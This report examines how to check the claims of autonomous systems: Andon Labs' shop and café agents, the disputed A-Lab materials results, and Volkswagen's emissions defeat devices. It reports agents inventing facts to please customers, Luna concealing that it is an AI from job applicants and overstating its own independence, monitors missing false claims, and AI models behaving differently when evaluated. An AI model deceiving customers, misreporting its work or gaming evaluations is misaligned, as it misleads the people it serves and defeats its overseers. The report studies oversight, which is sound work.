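In these three cases the person asking had helped to build the system and could recognise that the agent had made something up. Andon Labs also uses other AI models to monitor the agents' messages, but each monitor reads only a short stretch at a time, and the company acknowledges that the monitors often can't verify whether an agent is telling the truth. It therefore occasionally gives longer stretches to a reasoning model. Neither method sends a person to check the machine, and the published examples can't show how many false claims went unnoticed because the person asking didn't know the answer.

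Andon Labs thinks most of the false information its agents give is unintentional. An agent may no longer have the relevant fact in its context window (the text it can consider at once), or it may forget to look something up. The company considers the invented script and pricing team closer to intentional deception, and says nearly all its examples of deception involve an agent making something up to please a customer.

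Luna also did not always tell job applicants that it was an AI unless they asked. It explained that disclosing this would "likely deter good applicants before they even read the role". Applicants who didn't ask could not find out from the job listing.

### Luna's account of its own independence

Thirteen days after the shop opened, Andon Market's *On Running a Real Business*, a post in Luna's name, answered sceptics on Hacker News, an online forum for programmers. One of them had asked for logs that separated human decisions from the AI's. The post provided no logs, but said that Luna had researched and approved orders for tinned seafood and greeting cards, deals to sell art on consignment, and changes to the staff schedule. It added, "No human approved those decisions first." Petersson has also told Fortune that the business has zero human "decision-makers".

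Journalists describe more human involvement. An SFGate reporter who visited the shop wrote, as quoted by Slashdot, that Luna "still needs human beings to rubber stamp any 'decision' it makes". According to The Next Web, every important decision so far has followed a human prompt.

The best evidence concerns a dismissal in August 2026. Luna's post had said it could "technically" fire employees. One worker was late for 17 of 23 shifts. Luna issued warnings and arranged extra training for months, but had lost track of the attendance policy it had written. Andon Labs told it to search its memory for the policy and consider whether the worker was still a good fit. Luna then recommended letting the worker go, and people at Andon Labs reviewed the recommendation and carried it out. The Next Web based its account on the conversation logs. Without them, outsiders could fairly have summarized the event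 as "AI fires worker".

The two accounts may conflict less than they seem to, since Luna could order greeting cards alone and still need people for a dismissal. Luna also may not know whether anyone checks its orders. One of the vending agents wrote an email to MIT about licensing its algorithms, but the email failed a human review and was never sent. An agent in that position could honestly report that it had contacted MIT. Luna told Sherwood News that it cannot see every detail of the system it runs on, so its statement that nobody approved an order is weak evidence about any check that happens after it places the order.

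Credit is also hard to assign. Luna's post lists relationships with local artists among its achievements. Bloomberg News' *An AI agent takes over a store and orders too many candles* describes a programme for showing local artists' paintings that the store lead, Felix Johnson, helped to start "with Luna's blessing". The post may refer to a separate arrangement, but if it refers to this programme, it leaves out Johnson.

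Andon Labs has the logs that could settle most of this. Its business is finding its agents' failures, so it has reasons to publish them. But in September 2026 it announced Pion, a platform that lets other people hand a company over to an agent, so it also has a commercial interest in how independent Luna appears.

### What can be known without asking the agent

| Question | Evidence that does not rest on the agent's word | What remains open |
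|---|---|---|
| How much money is left? | The bank's record | Which costs Andon Labs pays from another account |
| What did the shop sell? | Card payments and kiosk records | Whether the goods reached the buyer intact |
| Did an order arrive? | The staff who open the boxes, and the supplier's invoice | Why the agent placed it |
| Who was at work? | Clerks, customers and camera footage | What they did there |
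| Who made a decision? | The operator's logs, if it releases them | Almost everything, if it does not |

Luna operates the kiosk and could record a sale wrongly, but it can't make a customer's bank send the money. This makes its sales much easier to verify than the drain agent's claims, because the drain agent's database contains only what that agent has entered.

A recorded sale can still have gone badly for the customer. Two visitors from a Boston hospital's division of digital psychiatry tried to buy mugs at Andon Market in June. Luna was offline, and nobody had authorised the clerk to take payment. They spent about two weeks exchanging emails with Luna and trying payment links that failed, and then the mugs arrived broken. The payment record would show a completed purchase, and only the buyers could report the damage.

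Press accounts disagree even about the bank balance. SFGate's reporter, who saw monitors in the shop displaying its sales to the dollar, wrote that Luna had $60,000 of its $100,000 left in September. The Hustle's *What happens when your AI boss is kinda dumb?* reports that the shop was "down $62k" after four months, which would leave $38,000. The figures would nearly agree if one publication had confused the money left with the money lost.

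The reported costs are also hard to reconcile with the fall in the balance. The Hustle reports rent of $7,500 a month, or $37,500 over five months. If the balance fell by only $40,000, the shop had just $2,500 plus its sales revenue to cover stock, wages and running the model. SFGate found the shop empty on a sunny weekday afternoon and described its revenue as far below the AI costs alone. Andon Labs probably pays some of the bills from another source, in which case the true loss is larger than the monitors indicate. Either way, the shop has not made a profit, and Andon Labs says it never expected one.

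The café has done no better. By mid-May it had sold about $5,700 worth of food and drink and spent more than $16,000 of its $21,000, partly on setting up. *Mona, the AI running a Stockholm café, still can't turn a profit* (Tuutti, 2026) reports that in November the café was still recording fewer than ten purchases on most days, and that on many days running Mona cost at least as much as the café took in. With less than $5,000 left in May, the café has presumably needed more money from Andon Labs to stay open. A screen in the café shows its revenue and balance in real time, according to Nova News' *Can AI chatbot Mona run a coffee shop?*

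### Bad judgement is a different problem

Most of the well-known stories about Luna and Mona involve poor decisions rather than false reports. Luna ordered 1,000 toilet seat covers for the staff bathroom and put the surplus 999 out on the shop floor. It picked a painter based in Afghanistan for a shopfront in San Francisco, and it booked an early-morning internet installation without checking that anyone could be there. Mona ordered 120 eggs for a café without a stove. When the baristas objected, it suggested using a high-speed oven, and they pointed out that the eggs would probably explode. It also bought 3,000 rubber gloves, 6,000 napkins and 22.5 kg of canned tomatoes for sandwiches that needed fresh tomatoes.

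Even a perfect check on Mona's reports would not have prevented these orders, because they were real and the records showed them accurately. The baristas noticed the purchases when the boxes arrived, and eventually put the oddest ones on a shelf they called the "Hall of Shame", where customers could see them.

The two problems can share a cause, though. Hanna Petersson of Andon Labs suspects that Mona over-orders because earlier orders drop out of its context window, after which it "completely forgets what she has ordered in the past". The safety report attributes some of the false answers that vending agents gave about customers' orders to the same gap in memory. An agent that has forgotten an order may place it again or tell a customer something untrue about it. Somebody will notice a storeroom full of surplus tomatoes, but a false answer leaves no such physical evidence.

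### Paying strangers on photographic proof

Luna and Mona work with the same few people every day, and Andon Labs can call any of them. An agent that needs a parcel collected in another city has no such staff, so it may hire someone through a marketplace such as RentAHuman. The agent posts the task, the price and the proof it wants. The payment is held in escrow, where neither side can access it, until the agent accepts the worker's evidence, which may be just a photograph, and releases the money.

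*Security Risks of AI Agents Hiring Humans*, a study from February 2026, examined 303 tasks posted on RentAHuman. Of these, 99 (32.7%) came through channels meant for software rather than the website's forms. This only roughly indicates how many came from agents, since a person can also write a script that posts a task. The study identified six kinds of abuse among the listings, including impersonation, reconnaissance of places and help getting past identity checks, at a median price of $25 per worker. It examined what people and agents asked for, so it provides little evidence of whether workers did the jobs or sent honest proof.

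A driver for the delivery company DoorDash appears to have used an AI-generated image as fake proof of delivery. In late December 2025, Byrne Hobart, a writer in Austin, Texas, posted online the image the driver had submitted, which showed a bag at Hobart's front door, and a picture of the real door with no bag. Hobart said the driver had marked the order as delivered immediately after accepting it. TechCrunch reported in January 2026 that DoorDash had removed the driver's account.

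Hobart caught the fake at once because he was at the address, waiting for his dinner. Software could also have flagged the suspicious time stamps without judging the picture, which is harder to authenticate. But when an agent pays someone to put up a poster, photograph a building site or clear a drain, there is often nobody waiting who would notice a fake. Cleaning workers in Gurugram have already tried to deceive the city with false GPS positions and generated street pictures.

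The shop's clerks also differ from marketplace workers in what they gain from a false report. A clerk who tells Luna that the coaster is an electrical cover gets the same wage regardless. A marketplace worker gets paid only if the agent accepts the photograph, and the agent may also benefit from accepting it if its operator judges it by completed errands. Neither the worker nor the agent has much to gain from a second check. The operator would benefit from one, but it hears about the job only from the agent.

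The worker reports to the agent and the agent reports to the operator, and errors can enter at both steps. Suppose the drain agent receives 1,960 sets of photographs, 98 of them (5%) are fake, and it spots half of the fakes it opens. If it opens every set, 49 fakes get through. If it opens only 300 chosen at random, it will see about 15 fakes and catch seven or eight, so roughly 90 get through. The operator receives nearly the same report in both cases. The operator can check the agent's log to see which sets it never opened, but to find the 49 fakes that the agent opened and accepted, the operator has to send someone to the drains who was not chosen by the crew or the agent.

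## A robotic laboratory that judged its own products

The agents that run the shop and the café have no instruments to inspect the things they report on. The A-Lab, a robotic laboratory at Lawrence Berkeley National Laboratory in California, had such an instrument and used it on every material it made. But the system that made the materials also interpreted the measurements, and chemists soon disputed its conclusions.

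In *An autonomous laboratory for the accelerated synthesis of novel materials* (Szymanski, Rendy and colleagues, 2023), the laboratory's builders reported that it had made 41 of 58 target compounds in 17 days. A correction in January 2026 changed the count to 36 of 57 and replaced "novel" with "inorganic" in the article's title.

### From target list to verdict

The targets came from the Materials Project, a public database of crystal structures, many of which exist only as calculations. Szymanski and colleagues picked compounds that should be stable and were missing from the Inorganic Crystal Structure Database, a large catalogue of known crystals. They removed any composition that appeared in a handbook or a collection of recipes extracted from more than 24,000 publications. That left 432 candidates, of which 146 should survive in air. The team chose 58 whose ingredients it could easily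 get.

The A-Lab then worked through the list in a loop:

1. One model, trained on published recipes, proposes up to five ways to make the target by analogy with similar materials. Another picks the temperature.
2. Robots weigh and mix the powders, heat them in a furnace for several hours and grind up the result.
3. An X-ray instrument scans the powder for eight minutes.
4. A neural network compares the scan with simulated scans of the target and of known compounds containing the same elements. A second program checks the match and estimates how much of each compound is present.
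5. If the target makes up more than half of the powder, the work on it ends. Otherwise an algorithm uses the reactions seen so far to propose another recipe.

A false success therefore inflates the count and also ends the search for a recipe that works. The researchers still had some part in the verdicts, because they analysed a scan by hand when the automatic match was poor.

### What a diffraction pattern shows

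The atoms in a crystal repeat in evenly spaced layers, which reflect X-rays strongly at certain angles and hardly at all at others. A plot of intensity against angle, called a diffraction pattern, therefore shows a row of peaks. The positions of the peaks depend on the distances between layers, and their heights depend on which atoms sit where. A mixture produces the peaks of all its components, overlaid in one pattern.

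To identify a powder, chemists propose a structure, or a mixture of several, and calculate the pattern it would produce. Software then adjusts details such as the spacing and the proportions until the calculated curve is as close as possible to the measured one. This is called Rietveld refinement. The usual measure of the remaining misfit is

R = √[ Σ wᵢ(yᵢ − cᵢ)² / Σ wᵢyᵢ² ]

where yᵢ is the measured intensity at angle i, cᵢ is the calculated intensity, and wᵢ gives more weight to the more precise readings.

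In the A-Lab, an AI agent steered this adjustment. According to the article's supplement, Szymanski and colleagues trained it on eight patterns, all from samples of one compound, and rewarded it for reducing R. It later recovered roughly the right proportions in test mixtures. But the reward didn't depend on whether the proposed compound was the right one, and a low R is weak evidence that it was. One small peak may be all that distinguishes two compounds, but *Challenges in High-Throughput Inorganic Materials Prediction and Autonomous Synthesis* (Leeman, Liu and colleagues, 2024) points out that missing a peak altogether may raise the misfit no more than getting the shape of the peaks slightly wrong.

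This is a particular problem with ordered and disordered versions of the same compound. In Mg₃NiO₄, a quarter of the metal atoms are nickel and the rest are magnesium. In the ordered version, nickel always occupies the same position in the repeating unit. In the disordered version, the two metals are scattered at random over the same sites. Both versions have nearly the same main peaks, but the ordered one also has some extra peaks.

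For Mg₃NiO₄, one of the extra peaks should appear near 21.1 degrees, and Leeman and colleagues found no such peak in the published pattern. The spacing of the atoms still gave away the composition. The repeating unit is 4.214 ångströms wide in pure magnesium oxide and 4.172 in pure nickel oxide (an ångström is a ten-billionth of a metre). The sample measured 4.203, which by simple interpolation means that about 26% of the metal was nickel. So the powder had almost exactly the intended composition, but it belonged to a family of mixed oxides that chemists had studied for years. (The A-Lab had failed to make this target, and the researchers finished it by hand.)

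Other cases are harder. Tin and antimony scatter X-rays almost equally, so swapping them barely changes the diffraction pattern. The predicted pattern of one target, Sn₂Sb₂Pb₄O₁₃, is almost identical to that of a known disordered compound related to the pigment Naples yellow. For another target, the peak that would identify it lies at 9.3 degrees, below the 10 degrees at which the A-Lab's scans began.

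The confusion starts in the Materials Project database, which represents every compound as ordered because standard calculations can't put three quarters of a magnesium atom on a site. A disordered compound that chemists have known for decades can therefore appear there as an ordered one that nobody has made.

### Four faults

The article passed peer review at Nature and appeared on 29 November 2023. Soon afterwards, Robert Palgrave, a chemist at University College London, raised serious problems with it on X. Leslie Schoop of Princeton University then contacted him to propose a fuller analysis, according to Chemistry World (2024).

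The result was the critique by Leeman and colleagues, published in March 2024. It covers 43 compounds, the 41 from the A-Lab and two that the researchers had finished by hand. By the A-Lab team's own classification, seven of these were only partial successes, with less than half of the powder consisting of the target. The critics found four kinds of fault in the remaining 36. (The corrected article also arrives at 36, but by a different route.)

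| Fault | Compounds affected, out of 36 |
|---|---|
| The calculated pattern fits so badly that it proves nothing | 18 |
| The structure fitted to the data is not the one predicted | 8 |
| Nothing shows the predicted order, and a disordered version is known | 24 |
| The compound is the predicted one, but others had already reported it | 3 |

Of the 36 compounds, 35 had at least one fault, and many had more than one. The critics think the 24 without evidence of order, two thirds of the total, are probably known disordered compounds.

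The A-Lab's poor fit for Ba₂ZrSnO₆ left several peaks unexplained. Leeman and colleagues accounted for all the obvious peaks with two unreacted ingredients and two known compounds. One of those compounds was the disordered version of the target, but it made up only 21% of the powder.

The substituted structures came from a rule that people had chosen. Szymanski and colleagues disclosed in their methods that when they suspected that disorder had caused a poor fit, they tried a disordered version of the target and still counted a match as a success. The critics saw this as changing the prediction to suit the result.

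Much of the dispute depends on that rule. The A-Lab made many of its targets if disordered versions count, but chemists already knew most of those versions. The ordered versions might be new, but the patterns don't show that the A-Lab made them. Leeman and colleagues count only the ordered versions, because order affects properties such as magnetism and catalysis. They accept that the A-Lab probably made three compounds as predicted, or 5% of its 58 targets, but conclude that it discovered nothing new because other chemists had already reported all three.

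### From 41 to 36

Gerbrand Ceder, who led the A-Lab project with Yan Zeng, replied on LinkedIn in December 2023. He supplied more data to support the results and accepted that a person could have done a better refinement, but said the aim had been "to show what an autonomous laboratory can achieve", as Chemistry World reports. This is a fair answer to the complaint that the analysis was crude, but not to the complaint that it was wrong, since an autonomous laboratory has to recognise what it has made to decide what to do next.

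The formal correction came more than two years later. Szymanski, Rendy and colleagues (2026), in *Author Correction*, report that they re-analysed the patterns by hand and that reviewers then assessed this work. The count changed in two steps:

| Step | Made | Targets | Rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original article | 41 | 58 | 71% |
| Remove Zn₂Cr₃FeO₈, which had been in the training data by mistake | 40 | 57 | 70% |
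| Set aside four compounds that X-ray diffraction alone could not settle | 36 | 57 | 63% |

For each claimed success, the researchers looked for known compounds that could explain the peaks and compared their fit with the target's. In the 36 confirmed cases, they could get a satisfactory fit only by including the target. This test is much better than the original because it can show when known compounds explain the peaks without the target.

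The evidence still supports less than the word "confirmed" might suggest. Szymanski and colleagues acknowledge that many samples contain prominent by-products, so a confirmed compound isn't necessarily pure. They also still count partly disordered versions of a target as the target, which explains much of the gap between their count of 36 and the critics' count of three. The two groups also disagreed about whether some of the badly fitted patterns showed the target in any form.

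### Made, but mostly not new

Measuring a powder can test the state claim that it contains Mg₃NiO₄, but it can't settle the claim that nobody has made Mg₃NiO₄ before, because that claim is about the scientific literature. The state claims mostly held up in the weaker form just described, but the novelty claim did not.

Szymanski and colleagues said that readers had misinterpreted "new", by which they had meant new to the platform. The original article used the word in that sense, but it also said that, to the best of the team's knowledge, 52 of the 58 targets had no previous synthesis reports, and its methods section described how the team had verified novelty. It is hard to read those passages as being only about the A-Lab's training data.

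The corrected supplement lists earlier work target by target. By a count of its entries, Szymanski and colleagues found reports of the same or a closely related composition for 44 of the 57 targets. The A-Lab had originally claimed success with 36 of those 44, but with only four of the 13 for which the researchers found none. The critics had doubted all four claims, three because the fits were so poor and one because the expected pattern is almost identical to that of a known compound.

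The comparison is rough, because the researchers may have searched harder for earlier reports of the disputed compounds. But it makes chemical sense, since the A-Lab based its first recipes on those for similar materials, and these recipes worked better when the materials were more alike. Making known materials, or close relatives of them, without a chemist at the bench is still an achievement, but it is different from discovering new ones.

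### What outsiders could check

The critics could check the A-Lab's 41 reported successes only because the team had published a diffraction pattern and a structure file for each one. The patterns were available only as graphs, so Leeman and colleagues traced them with software. Because the software had trouble with the green dots that marked the measurements, they reconstructed the measured curve from the calculated fit and the plotted difference. They admit that this lowered the quality of the data, but it was still good enough to show missing peaks. The structure files showed the substitutions.

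This suggests that an overseer should ask an agent for the measurement behind each verdict, including failures, in a form that someone else can reinterpret. The original article promised patterns only for the successes, so outsiders could look for false successes but not for compounds that the A-Lab had made and overlooked.

Publishing the X-ray data doesn't make up for the limits of the measurement. Nobody has alleged tampering, but the critique and the A-Lab team's re-analysis both relied on the lab's own scans, and neither involved making the compounds again.

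Measuring the products' composition would have helped with some of the doubts. Several chemical societies expect reports of new materials to include composition as well as structure. The A-Lab team did measure the composition of one failed product. They found 0.37 phosphorus atoms per metal atom, where the ingredients should have given 0.66, and concluded that some of the phosphate had evaporated. The same technique could have tested whether calcium had entered a compound that looked like plain nickel phosphate. It could not have distinguished an ordered compound from a disordered one, because both versions contain the same elements in the same proportions. For that, chemists sometimes use neutrons, which can distinguish metals that are hard to tell apart with X-rays.

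### How later laboratories confirm their results

The group behind the A-Lab has since published a framework for automated X-ray analysis that flags ambiguous results for a human expert, according to Dairaghi in *Move over ChatGPT, here come AI-generated crystals*. Flagging can't catch errors in results that the program wrongly classifies as clear, so the expert should also check a random sample of the unflagged results.

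Other laboratories build in a second measurement. A referee's report on Cooper and colleagues' *Autonomous mobile robots for exploratory synthetic chemistry* describes workflows that use at least two techniques, mass spectrometry (which weighs molecules) and nuclear magnetic resonance (which gives information about their structure). A wrong product with the same weight as the right one will often differ in structure. The approach may be harder to apply to powders like the A-Lab's. Susan Latturner, a chemist at Florida State University, told Chemistry World that changing the composition of a molecular compound usually alters it in obvious ways, whereas an inorganic solid can keep the same overall structure. For inorganic powders, Szymanski and colleagues now recommend adding electron microscopy and mass spectrometry.

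Two reviews from 2026, *Accelerated Emergence of Self-Driving Laboratories for Accelerating Materials Discovery* and *Artificial Intelligence Empowered New Materials*, still credit the A-Lab with the original figure of 41 new compounds. Both may have been written before the correction appeared, but the critique had been in print since March 2024.

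## Volkswagen's diesel cars and the move from the laboratory to the road

Volkswagen installed software in nearly half a million American diesel cars to cheat on emissions tests. *EPA's In-Use Emissions Testing and Volkswagen's "Defeat Devices"* (Yacobucci, 2015), a briefing for the US Congress, explains that the software ran the pollution controls properly during an official test and cut them back on the road. The test readings were accurate, but on the road the cars gave off 10 to 40 times the permitted amount of nitrogen oxides, which harm people's health and help to form smog.

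### A test with a published timetable

To certify a car, a technician drives it on rollers (a chassis dynamometer), so the wheels turn while the car stays in place, and instruments analyse the exhaust. The technician has to follow a driving cycle, a graph of the required speed at each second. The US city cycle, FTP-75, lasts 1,877 seconds (about 31 minutes), covers 17.77 km and averages 34 km/h.

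*Real-World Exhaust Emissions from Modern Diesel Cars* (Franco, Posada Sánchez and colleagues, 2014) explains that regulators need narrow test conditions to compare cars and hold them all to the same standard. But a test on rollers leaves out hills, hard acceleration, air conditioning, traffic and weather. The test cycle is also public, so engineers know years in advance exactly how the car will be driven during the test.

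A defeat device exploits this knowledge. *How They Did It*, a 2017 study of engine software by Contag, Li and colleagues, divides the device into two parts. One monitors the car for anything that rules out a test, and the other changes how the engine runs once a test is ruled out. Between 1991 and 1995, General Motors used the air conditioning in its Cadillacs to rule out a test, because laboratories tested cars with it off. When a driver switched it on, the engine moved to a richer fuel mixture that cured a stalling problem but raised carbon monoxide emissions above the limit.

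Volkswagen's software treated a drive as a test until something ruled that out. Missing a real test would make the car fail it, while running in test mode on an ordinary drive only made the car run clean for a while. When the engine started, the software entered test mode if a few temperatures and the air pressure lay within very broad ranges (−50 to 140°C for the coolant), which they nearly always did.

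From about 2007, the software also compared the car's progress with stored driving cycles. Let t be the time since the car first exceeded a set speed, and d the distance it has covered. For each stored profile i, engineers set a lower curve Lᵢ and an upper curve Uᵢ. The profile remains possible as long as

Lᵢ(t) ≤ d ≤ Uᵢ(t)

Once the car leaves this band, the software rules out that profile for the rest of the trip. One version that Contag and colleagues examined had seven profiles and left test mode when it had ruled out all of them. A car that begins with ten minutes on a motorway at 100 km/h covers nearly 17 km, which is almost the full distance of the 31-minute US city cycle, so the software would soon rule out that profile.

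In road mode, the engine injected fuel differently and could recirculate less of its exhaust. Recirculation lowers nitrogen oxides but produces more soot, which wears out the filter that traps it, so cutting back the controls on the road made the filter last longer. Contag and colleagues cite a complaint by New York's attorney general alleging that Volkswagen's filter would have lasted only 50,000 miles in normal use, when the rules required 120,000.

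AI models, too, can sometimes recognise an evaluation and behave differently during it.

### Why the official checks found nothing

American regulators had two checks besides certification. Carmakers had to run their own tests on cars already in use, under the In-Use Verification Program. The Environmental Protection Agency (EPA), the federal regulator, also tested a few dozen cars a year at its own laboratory in Michigan. Yacobucci reports that neither check indicated a problem with the Volkswagens.

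A few dozen cars is a small sample, but a larger one would not have helped. The sampling formula for drains needs one more term here. If f is the share of false claims and s is the chance that an inspection exposes a false claim when it meets one, then

chance of finding at least one false claim = 1 − (1 − f × s)ⁿ

An inspector who looks only through the grate has an s of 0.5 and can make up for it by visiting twice as often. More tests on the standard cycle would have helped the EPA little with Volkswagen's cars, because s was close to zero. Even if the EPA had tested every car on the rollers, nearly all of them would have passed.

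The agency's way of choosing cars to test didn't help expose the excess emissions either. It picked some at random and others based on certification data, carmakers' in-use results and consumer complaints. The software hid the excess emissions from both the certification data and the in-use results. Drivers had little to complain about, since they couldn't measure nitrogen oxides and may have enjoyed better performance or fuel economy. The telecom customers in Advani's study, by contrast, could see for themselves that a phone still had no signal.

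### Three cars on Californian roads

The study that exposed Volkswagen was meant to show European legislators that clean diesel cars were feasible. Researchers in Europe had found that diesels emitted much more on the road than in the laboratory, so the International Council on Clean Transportation (ICCT), a research organisation, turned to cars sold under America's stricter limits. It hired a team at West Virginia University for about $69,000, according to the team's presentation, *The VW Story and Its Impact on Future In-use Emissions Compliance* (Carder, Besch and colleagues, 2016).

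Thompson, Carder and colleagues (2014), in *In-Use Emissions Testing of Light-Duty Diesel Vehicles in the United States*, describe the tests, which took place in spring 2013. The team put a portable emissions measurement system, a set of gas analysers connected to the tailpipe, on three cars:

- a Volkswagen Jetta with a trap that stores nitrogen oxides until the engine burns extra fuel to purge it,
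- a Volkswagen Passat that injects urea into the exhaust to turn them into nitrogen and water, and
- a BMW that also uses urea.

All three vehicles had covered less than 15,000 miles and showed no fault codes. The team drove them on five routes, including a motorway, city streets in Los Angeles, San Diego and San Francisco, and a mountain road. It also drove the Passat nearly 4,000 km between California and Washington State.

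The two Volkswagens then went on the rollers at the laboratory of the California Air Resources Board, the state regulator, where the team got a result on the official test cycle. On the Passat, they also ran the portable instruments alongside the laboratory's own, to rule out instrument error as the cause of any high reading on the road.

The US limit was 0.07 grams of nitrogen oxides per mile, or 0.0435 g/km (0.07 ÷ 1.609 km per mile), which Carder and colleagues round to 0.044. The grams on the road and the gap in the last row are calculated from this figure.

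| | Jetta | Passat |
|---|---|---|
| On the rollers | 0.022 g/km | 0.016 g/km |
| Share of the limit | 51% | 37% |
| On the five road routes | 15–35 times the limit | 5–20 times the limit |
| In grams | 0.65–1.52 g/km | 0.22–0.87 g/km |
| Road compared with rollers | 30–69 times | 14–54 times |

If anything, the test conditions should have made emissions lower on the road. The official cycle includes a cold start, which normally raises emissions, while the road trips began with a warm engine.

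The BMW's emissions were about ten times the limit on the mountain road but met the standard on the other four routes, so the portable instruments and Californian traffic were unlikely to have caused the Volkswagens' results. Yacobucci also takes the BMW's results as a sign that Volkswagen could have built a compliant car.

Some of the results did not point to cheating. On the long trip the Passat averaged 0.26 g/km, six times the limit, but it stayed below the limit on flat stretches with the cruise control on. Hills and filter cleaning also seemed to affect emissions. Thompson and colleagues warn that they tested only three cars, which differed in maker or technology, and that their conclusions apply only to those cars.

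That warning is right about diesel cars in general, since nobody can estimate the share of dirty diesels from three examples. It is perhaps too cautious about other Jettas and Passats. Cars of the same model and year generally share the same software, so a strange result in one is fair evidence about thousands of others, whereas a silted drain is little evidence about the drains on the next street. AI agents are more like cars in this respect, because copies of the same model tend to behave alike, although their instructions and tools can differ a good deal more than two Jettas do.

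### From a discrepancy to an admission

The team presented its data in March 2014 and delivered its final report on 15 May. ICCT informed the EPA, the California board and Volkswagen. Volkswagen blamed a software problem and said a voluntary recall would fix it. It gave notice of the recall in December 2014.

California then checked whether the repair had worked. The board's compliance letter to Volkswagen, dated 18 September 2015, describes tests of a repaired car on the official cycles and on the road, where it still emitted much more than it should have. To investigate under controlled conditions, the board's engineers put the car back on the rollers and repeated one phase of the standard test over and over. The car injected more urea after starting, as the recall was supposed to ensure, but didn't sustain the increase, and its emissions rose. The time and distance curves suggest why repeating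 a phase could reveal this, since the car's driving would eventually stop matching any test cycle stored in its memory.

According to the EPA's notice of violation, none of Volkswagen's further technical explanations accounted for the results, and it became clear that the two regulators would not certify the company's 2016 diesel models without an adequate one. On 3 September 2015, almost 16 months after the final report, Volkswagen's engineers admitted to the California board that the cars had a defeat device. The EPA issued its notice 15 days later.

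The discrepancy gave the regulators a reason to investigate, but it could not have established its cause on its own. Europe had known of similar discrepancies for some time, and its system of government testing before sale had not uncovered the software. Yacobucci notes that European rules at the time did not provide for surveillance tests of cars already on the road. A gap between two measurements has many possible causes, and the company being checked usually knows more of them than the checker does.

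Retesting ruled out those explanations one at a time. The recall made Volkswagen's excuse testable. If a software fault had caused the emissions, the repaired cars should have run clean, but they did not.

The power to refuse certification probably did most to end the argument. A regulator has to prove an offence before it can impose a fine, and the threat of fines had not deterred carmakers. Volkswagen had already paid $120,000 to settle a case over defeat devices in its 1973 models. Without certificates, Volkswagen could not sell its new diesels, so the company had to provide an explanation. This is only one case, so nobody can say whether the refusal would have worked without the retests. A city could similarly withhold payment for all 1,960 drains until the agent's operator explains why three of the 59 opened by an inspector were full.

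### Reading the engine's software

The regulators inferred from the exhaust that the cars had the device. After the scandal broke, Contag and colleagues inspected the mechanism directly by studying an engine computer that Bosch supplied to Volkswagen and Fiat, among others. Bosch wrote the code, and the carmakers set the numbers that controlled it.

To learn what the code was for, the researchers first turned to Bosch's technical documents, which they found on websites for enthusiasts who tune their own engines. The documents included a function with the innocuous name "acoustic condition". The researchers then wrote a program called CurveDiff, which searches a copy of an engine's software for the block that compares distance with time and extracts its curves. They ran it on 926 copies, many of them from Volkswagen's own portal for repair shops. It identified a potential defeat device in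 406 of them, spanning eight years and more than a dozen models.

Finding the code does not prove that a carmaker had switched it on. jmason.ie's *How they did it* (2017) excerpts the results, which report at least one active profile in 333 of the 406 and an effect on exhaust recirculation in at least 268. The excerpt also describes Passat software from 3 December 2014 that checked the angle of the steering wheel, presumably because a car being tested on rollers doesn't need steering. Volkswagen gave notice of its recall that month. The date alone doesn't show that this was the recall software, but somebody was still improving the test detection while the company was promising a repair.

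Such an analysis can cover hundreds of software versions without hiring a car, and it can show how a device works, which tailpipe measurements cannot. But Contag and colleagues got many of their documents from unofficial sources and could not be certain they were authentic, although they confirmed that key parts matched the code. Their program also finds only one family of devices, and the Fiat 500X had no trace of it. They read that car's documents and software by hand and found a simpler arrangement. The engine purged its nitrogen oxide trap less often from 26 minutes and 40 seconds after starting, when the roughly 20-minute European test cycle would have ended.

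A week before the first public accusation, Fiat Chrysler had denied that its diesels could detect a laboratory test. In a narrow sense, a timer doesn't detect anything, but it has much the same effect as detecting the test.

Researchers also can't tell from the code how many grams come out of the exhaust. Contag and colleagues automatically verified the effect on only one engine system. One of them, Felix Domke, had earlier found the function in the software of his own Volkswagen Sharan and confirmed it by driving the test cycle and logging the data, as he explained in a talk transcribed on Amara. In both the Volkswagen and the Fiat cases, suspicious emissions were known before the researchers published their analysis, so it's unclear how often anyone would find an unsuspected device by reading software alone.

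Outsiders seldom have the documents that made this kind of analysis possible. ICCT's *VW defeat devices* points them to a seven-step method that tests a vehicle in different conditions to look for suspicious changes in emissions. An AI model is even harder to inspect, because its behaviour comes from billions of numbers that no engineer set by hand or labelled. An overseer can still read the instructions, tool permissions and logs around the model, but that is roughly like reading the carmaker's settings without the code that uses them.

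### Europe's test on the road

Europe's problem went well beyond Volkswagen. In October 2014, Franco and colleagues combined measurements taken with portable equipment on 15 recent diesel cars from six manufacturers, including the three from the West Virginia study. The data covered 97 trips and more than 6,400 km. On average, the cars emitted 7.1 times Europe's newest limit for nitrogen oxides, ranging from 1.0 times for the best car to 25.4 times for the worst. Much of the pollution came in bursts of a few seconds, mostly during ordinary driving such as climbing a hill or pulling away from a standstill.

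European regulators were already planning a road test. From September 2017, new models had to pass it with portable instruments on board, in addition to the laboratory test. At first, EU Regulation 2016/646 allowed a car to emit up to 2.1 times the laboratory limit on the road. The EU also began requiring each member state to run a minimum number of independent tests every year. The ICCT reports that China, India, South Korea and the United States now also test emissions in real driving.

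It is harder to say how far the road test closed the gap. According to the ICCT, diesels certified to the strictest standards, including some newer models, still sometimes emit two to four times the limit. That range can't be compared directly with the average of seven times the limit, because it describes only the bad cases. A car that emitted twice the limit might also have passed under the first version of the rules.

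ICCT also estimates that 16 million diesels with suspicious emissions were still on Europe's roads in 2025, 11 million of them with extreme levels. They are among the 53 million diesels sold between 2009 and 2019, and most of those years came before the road test. The estimate therefore shows that a bad test can cause harm long after it is replaced, but it is weak evidence of whether the replacement works. Comparing similar cars from just before and just after the change, using the same instruments, would be more informative.

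Carmakers could also tune their cars to the new road test. Volkswagen's trick of recognizing a test from time and distance works badly when traffic decides the speed. But a road test still has limits on temperature, altitude and driving style, and an engineer can make a car clean within those limits while caring less about its emissions outside them. Such tuning could explain the high emissions of some newer cars, but so could worn parts or poor design, and these three explanations can't be separated using ICCT's figures.

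Measurements outside the official limits would help. Carder and colleagues suggested wider ranges of temperature and altitude, and "surprise" driving cycles or cycles that regulators update periodically. The EPA moved in this direction a week after its notice of violation, warning carmakers that it might require extra tests to look for defeat devices. Another option is to measure the exhaust of passing cars with roadside sensors. The cars carry no test equipment and follow no prescribed route, so software has little to detect. A single reading covers only a moment of one car's journey, but thousands of readings can show which models to test for longer.

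The drainage department could likewise vary what it asks for, sometimes requesting that a camera be run through the pipe, or it could send someone to look at the street in heavy rain.

### When a difference becomes a defeat device

Volkswagen's admission settled what its software was for, but most cases have no such admission. About 1.6 million owners sued Volkswagen and other carmakers in England over diesels of roughly the same period. On 10 July 2026, the High Court in London ruled on 20 sample cars made by Mercedes-Benz, Ford, Renault, Nissan and Peugeot-Citroën.

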